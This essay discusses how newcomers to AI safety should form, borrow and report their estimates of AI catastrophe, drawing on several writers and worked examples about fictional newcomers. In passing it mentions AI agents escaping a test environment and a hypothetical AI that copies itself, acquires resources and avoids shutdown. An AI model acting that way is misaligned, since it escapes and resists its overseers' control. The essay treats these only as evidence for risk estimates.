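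A newcomer's own p(doom) may not be more accurate than a borrowed one. Nanda is unconvinced that forming your own view makes you more accurate, because he can easily think of people who are smarter than he is and have studied a problem for longer. He values an inside view mostly for motivation, since it is hard to work on something you don't believe in. That is a good reason for a researcher to have one, but Lena only wants to know how worried to be.

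### Why Nanda thinks inside views are overrated

In a later post, Nanda argued that an inside view feels true more often than it is true. Many people in AI safety find their own inside views compelling, but these views contradict each other, so they can't all be right.

He suggested two crude alternatives. You could list five leading alignment researchers and take a majority vote on every question, or pick one of them at random and adopt all of that person's beliefs. He didn't think either was great, but predicted they would beat the vast majority of inside views. Nobody seems to have tested this. For p(doom), the list would also leave out people who considered the arguments and then chose other work.

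Nobody can form a complete inside view anyway. If you trusted nobody else, you would have to understand economics, computer hardware, international relations, finance, deep learning and politics to work out when advanced AI will arrive. Nanda guesses that nobody is close to being an expert in all of them. A newcomer who thinks she needs this much knowledge before she can have an opinion or a job in the field could easily end up paralysed, as Nanda nearly did.

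One commenter replied that nobody recommends reasoning without any deference. The commenter claimed an inside view on one method of forecasting AI, even though its data on computer chips came from other people. The commenter and the person they answered seem to disagree less about how much a person can work out alone than about what to call the result.

Nanda tries hard to form his own views but defers a lot on big decisions. He tells people who find forming their own views too stressful that they can stop and do what someone more competent recommends.

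### When to defer

Joey Savoie (2022), in *Deference Culture in EA*, argues that people should defer less as they learn more. Someone who has never looked under the hood of a car should trust the mechanic, but someone who has spent thousands of hours on engines may know more than the mechanic about a rare part. In one of his examples, John has read a single book on effective altruism and gives to the charities that an evaluator recommends. Savoie thinks this is the ideal choice for John. Sally has years of experience and has investigated some projects that most people in the movement don't know about, but she gives her money to the movement's grantmakers because she assumes they must know better, which Savoie considers a real loss.

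He thinks beginners can defer to an evaluator about which charity is best, but that even they should check whether the evaluator is any good by reading some of its work, testing a few of its assumptions and looking up its critics. Asking the leader of a local group instead would be "just a different deferral". Lena could similarly find out whether her podcast guest deserves her trust before she takes on the technical arguments.

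Savoie's readers disagreed about whether people in effective altruism defer too much, though they had only impressions and no measurements. Stefan Schubert thought many defer too little, because people naturally give their own beliefs too much weight and the movement probably hasn't fully corrected for this. Kokotajlo suspected that its members defer about as much as law students do and are just more likely to say so, but he thought they should defer less on average and was particularly frustrated by deference on AI timelines.

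The researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt distinguishes between believing someone because they probably know better and going along with someone because they are in charge. An employee who confuses the two can come to believe what was only meant to be a working assumption. He also warns that deferring goes badly when people can't exchange enough information. The extreme case is reading an expert's article and then acting on what you imagine the expert would say. Lena would be doing this if she stopped paying into her pension because of the podcast, since the guest knows nothing about her age or savings.

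Cotton-Barratt thinks beginners should defer to experts when they learn an established subject, while asking why those experts believe what they do. But he deliberately doesn't extend this advice to fields without agreed measures of progress, which seem to include the study of AI doom.

### Saying whom you defer to

Clarke (2022), in *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to*, made the more modest request that people say when they are deferring to someone else, even if they just chose Ajeya Cotra because she seems to have thought about it most. He suspected that few of the people who state AI timelines have worked them out, and that everybody treats everybody else's as independent when they may all come from the same ten people. He also wanted listeners to ask speakers who they are deferring to. He thought discussions of p(doom) would probably benefit from the same habit.

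A reader, Evan Gaensbauer, gave an example of how borrowed opinions spread. In 2018, more than a dozen people told him that AI was about to reach some threshold, and said they had heard it from smart people they trusted. He talked to a couple of those people, who had heard it from other smart people and from Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind. Gaensbauer no longer remembers what the threshold was, but about a year later Hassabis turned out to be right. Even so, the number of people repeating the claim was no reason to believe it.

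Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who used to work at Yudkowsky's institute, has written three essays on the subject. In *Dangers of deference* (2022), he points out that a borrowed opinion doesn't come with the details that produced it, so its holder can't revise it properly. When AI agents escape from a test environment, for example, Lena's guest knows whether he had already expected this, but Lena doesn't, so she can't tell whether her 95% should go up. She may also stop looking for information, since she is going to defer anyway.

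People who infer an expert's beliefs from what the expert does can also end up with beliefs the expert never held. If Lena found out that her guest has no pension, she might decide that he expects to die before he retires, when he may just manage money badly. One commenter replied that borrowing beliefs is massively more efficient, and probably more accurate, as long as you borrow from mainstream thinkers and not from contrarians. That is sensible, but the mainstream view on this subject is hard to identify.

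In *The problem of graceful deference* (November 2025), Benson-Tilsen recalls working on decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose, in 2016. When people asked why, he gave a long technical justification. He now wishes he had said he was doing it mainly because Yudkowsky had been working on it, it seemed interesting and he knew maths. He thinks people who followed Yudkowsky put too much effort into technical research and too little into convincing everyone not to build dangerous AI. In his view, they could have kept deferring and still avoided making this mistake together if they had said whom they were deferring to. Critics could then have answered Yudkowsky instead of an apparent consensus.

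Wei Dai, another longtime writer on AI risk, objected that several of Yudkowsky's strategic mistakes had seemed obvious to him at the time, and that he had argued against them in posts and comments. He thought people planning careers in AI risk could have studied these questions first. Benson-Tilsen replied that becoming an expert on even one of them could take a whole career, and that he had told dozens of newcomers to defer less.

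Wei Dai's objection is strong, because admitting that you defer to Yudkowsky doesn't make you read his critics. But it applies mainly to people choosing a career in the field. Somebody who only talks about AI with friends can say in one sentence where she got her number, which is enough to help them avoid counting the same estimate twice.

*Tools for deferring gracefully*, from the same month, lists some signs that a person may be deferring: they associate an idea with someone in particular, can't easily recall the arguments for it, or feel nervous about saying the opposite. Benson-Tilsen thinks deferring is respectable if you admit it, and that the worst option is to defer while pretending not to.

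He also describes mentoring many newcomers to AI safety. At workshops, they asked established experts what was important and what to work on. He tried to show them that they were adopting a consensus, but never figured out how. His experience suggests that telling people to think for themselves may not be enough.

### Arguments that somebody else selected

A newcomer who tries to form her own view will probably start by reading, often from texts someone else chose. The introductory guide's reading list begins with MIRI's explanation of why AI safety matters. It also includes Nanda's essay, a Vox article and a video by the AI safety educator Robert Miles. It names no sceptic. A list put together by sceptics could be just as one-sided.

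A newcomer's choice of which arguments to read can greatly change her estimate. Suppose there are ten good, separate arguments about AI risk, five that double the odds of catastrophe and five that halve them. If she starts at 10%, or odds of 1 to 9, and reads all ten, she will end up back at 10%. Reading only the worrying five would take her to 32 to 9, or 78%, and reading only the reassuring five would take her to 1 to 288, or about 0.3%. In either of the last two cases, her view feels independent because she has followed every step and taken nobody's number, but she has borrowed someone's judgment about which arguments are worth reading.

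Emrik, a reader of Clarke's post, made a similar point about conversations. When someone gives you technical reasons why AI is a certain number of years away, you may think you are responding to the reasons when you are using them as an excuse to defer. He asked whether the person would have mentioned the counterarguments if they knew them, and how you came to be talking to that person.

An argument is no less sound when a worried person recommends it, but the reader is missing whatever counts against it. She can partly correct for this by asking what the list would look like if the danger were small. A pessimist could probably find five worrying articles either way, so she learns little from their number.

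One of Savoie's readers described a researcher who comes up with original ideas but gets 80% of outside opinions from colleagues at the same institute. Kokotajlo replied that this was a filter bubble, not deference. He was right that they are different problems, and a filter bubble is harder to admit to because people don't know what they haven't heard. Still, a newcomer can say that her view comes from a reading list her group leader chose, so that listeners know not to treat her view and the leader's as fully independent.

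Adding critics to the list helps only if she reads them fairly. In a comment on Clarke's post, Geoffrey Miller worried about "anti-deference", in which a group reacts to an unpopular expert by becoming more confident that the opposite is true. If Gary Marcus says that today's methods can't lead to human-level AI, people who dislike him may conclude that it will arrive even sooner, and so let him influence their estimate as much as his admirers do.

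### Changing lenders

Suppose Lena becomes so frightened that she can't sleep, looks for reassurance, and adopts the superforecasters' 0.38% from the 2022 tournament. She is still borrowing her estimate, though she may think she has started reasoning for herself. Her odds have moved from 19 to 1 in favour of doom to about 262 to 1 against it, a factor of about 5,000. She has made this change without examining a single argument, and even twelve separate arguments that each halved the odds of doom wouldn't quite justify it.

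The switch could still be an improvement. It may be reasonable to prefer forecasters with a good record to a podcast guest, if she would have preferred them whatever they said. She can test this by imagining the numbers swapped, with the guest at 0.38% and the superforecasters at 95%. If she would then have stayed with the guest, she chose the superforecasters for their number rather than their record.

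Lena has a better case for her estimate if she moves to a broader panel, particularly one that includes people who agree with her guest. In *Epistemic deference*, Rice distinguishes averaging many people's views from picking one person to defer to. Someone who picks one person can be completely deferential and still ignore nearly everybody. Averaging makes Lena less dependent on one person's mistakes, though it helps less if the panel's members all learned from each other. Instead of giving her 0.38%, a broad panel would have shown her that experts disagree enormously, which is less comforting but more accurate.

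She could also have a good reason to stop relying on her first source without knowing what the next one says. For instance, if she learns that the guest misrepresented his critics, she should trust him less, even if everyone else turns out to be more pessimistic.

Hearing a lower probability of catastrophe than your own can be a reason to raise yours. Emrik gives an example in which two people both start with odds of 1 to 6, or about 14%. One finds evidence that raises her odds to 2 to 1, or 67%. The other finds entirely separate evidence that raises his to 1 to 2, or 33%. His evidence tripled the odds, so she should triple hers too, to 6 to 1, or 86%. If she instead feels relieved to hear 33% and averages their probabilities, she will wrongly come down to 50%. She can only work out the right update if she knows his starting odds and that his evidence is separate from hers, which newcomers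 seldom do.

### One newcomer's case

Omar is an invented teacher who is thinking of retraining to work on AI safety. Before he visits a local group or looks anything up, he writes, "AI causes human extinction by 2100: 8%." He has already seen Hubinger's 10% in a headline, so his estimate isn't completely independent. But it gives him something to compare other numbers with, and the experiments on advice provide some indirect support for writing it down first.

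He then borrows an exercise from Nanda. He opens a blank document, sets a timer for an hour, and writes out the case for taking the danger seriously, followed by every objection he can think of. No experiment supports this step, but it should at least show him which parts he can't explain.

Next he looks up some published figures and records who gave them, when, and what they were about.

| Whose estimate | Date | Outcome | Time span | Figure |
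|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger | September 2026 | AI kills all humans | Within ten years | More than 10% |
| Dario Amodei | September 2025 | Things go "really, really badly" | None given | 25% |
| Geoffrey Hinton, his own impression | June 2024 | Existential risk | None given | More than 50% |
| Experts in the tournament, median | 2022 | Extinction | By 2100 | 3% |
| Superforecasters in the tournament, median | 2022 | Extinction | By 2100 | 0.38% |
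| Experts on the standing panel, median | 2026 | More than 10% of people die within five years | By 2100 | 5% |

Only the two tournament figures answer exactly the question Omar asked himself. Hubinger's estimate covers just the next ten years, but anyone who accepts it must also put the probability of extinction by 2100 above 10%. The standing panel's 5% includes disasters that most people survive, so the same experts would presumably give a lower figure for extinction. Omar can't tell how Amodei's or Hinton's estimate compares with his own.

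There is good evidence that this step is worth the trouble, because several news reports in September 2026 changed the speaker, deadline or outcome of Hubinger's estimate. Articles also misreport forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* responds to substantial errors about the group's forecasts in articles, including one in The Guardian. People also change how they state their own forecasts. *Broad Timelines* quotes Amodei as saying in January 2025 that AI smarter than almost all humans was "most likely" to arrive in 2026 or 2027, but a month later he said "possibly".

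So Omar should look for the speaker's own statement and check that it is the latest one. For example, the blogger Scott Alexander listed his beliefs in Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* after somebody misinterpreted them. He defines human-level AI as AI that can do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, and gives it a 25% chance of arriving by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. Omar could copy that into his table without guessing what Alexander means.

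At the group's first meeting, Omar asks its eight members for their estimates. Six say 60%, one says 15% and one says 10%, so the median is 60%. Then he asks where the estimates came from. Five of the six who said 60% took the number from a talk by the sixth, who leads the group. Counting each source once leaves 60%, 15% and 10%, with a median of 15%.

Published estimates can be linked too. In *AI timelines deference*, an analysis of the data from Clarke's survey, mccaffary notes that some of the people and organisations others defer to have highly correlated views, as their joint reports show. Counting the same evidence twice certainly overstates its weight, and the cascade experiments show that people follow each other. But nobody seems to have tested whether newcomers who trace their sources end up with more accurate estimates.

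Omar now writes down what would change his mind. He would raise his estimate if independent evaluators found an AI system that could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Benson-Tilsen recommends also saying what would make you stop deferring to someone, so Omar decides to stop deferring to the group's leader if the leader can't explain the best objection to his own view. This step rests more on good sense than on evidence, and its main use is to stop Omar from explaining away bad news later. He shouldn't expect the evaluators' findings to settle the matter, since the people in the eight-week collaboration didn't expect that either.

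After a few weeks of reading both pessimists and sceptics, Omar's own impression has risen to 15%. But he knows he is a beginner and that large panels give lower figures, so his all-things-considered credence is 5%. When the group asks, he gives both numbers and says that the difference comes mainly from the panels, as Aird's norms require. A commenter on *broad timelines* similarly gives even odds that AI will fully automate AI research within five years, and adds that deferring to other experts wouldn't change this much.

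Keeping the two estimates apart is sensible, but it may be hard to do for long. Emrik warns that they "bleed into each other over time". Writing both down with a date should help Omar, although no study shows that it does.

Finally, he asks which of his decisions depends on the number. In *enough about ai timelines we already know what we need to*, the leader of the campaign group PauseAI US argues that most changes in timelines don't matter to someone with a strong plan. She thinks people discuss them partly because it feels like a game. A commenter strongly disagreed, arguing that campaigners need to know whether the current American administration will still be in office when the most important decisions about AI are made. Both can be right, because the number may matter for some decisions and not others.

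Omar can keep attending the group whether the risk is 0.4% or 40%. Leaving his job is a bigger decision, but it depends less on whether the risk is 5% or 15% than on whether he would be good at the work, which he can't learn from an expert's p(doom). He can find out by taking an evening course while he keeps teaching. Benson-Tilsen likewise advises people to keep important parts of their lives stable while they question big ideas. He quotes Descartes, who adopted a provisional code of conduct before he began doubting everything, and compared it to having somewhere to live while rebuilding a house.
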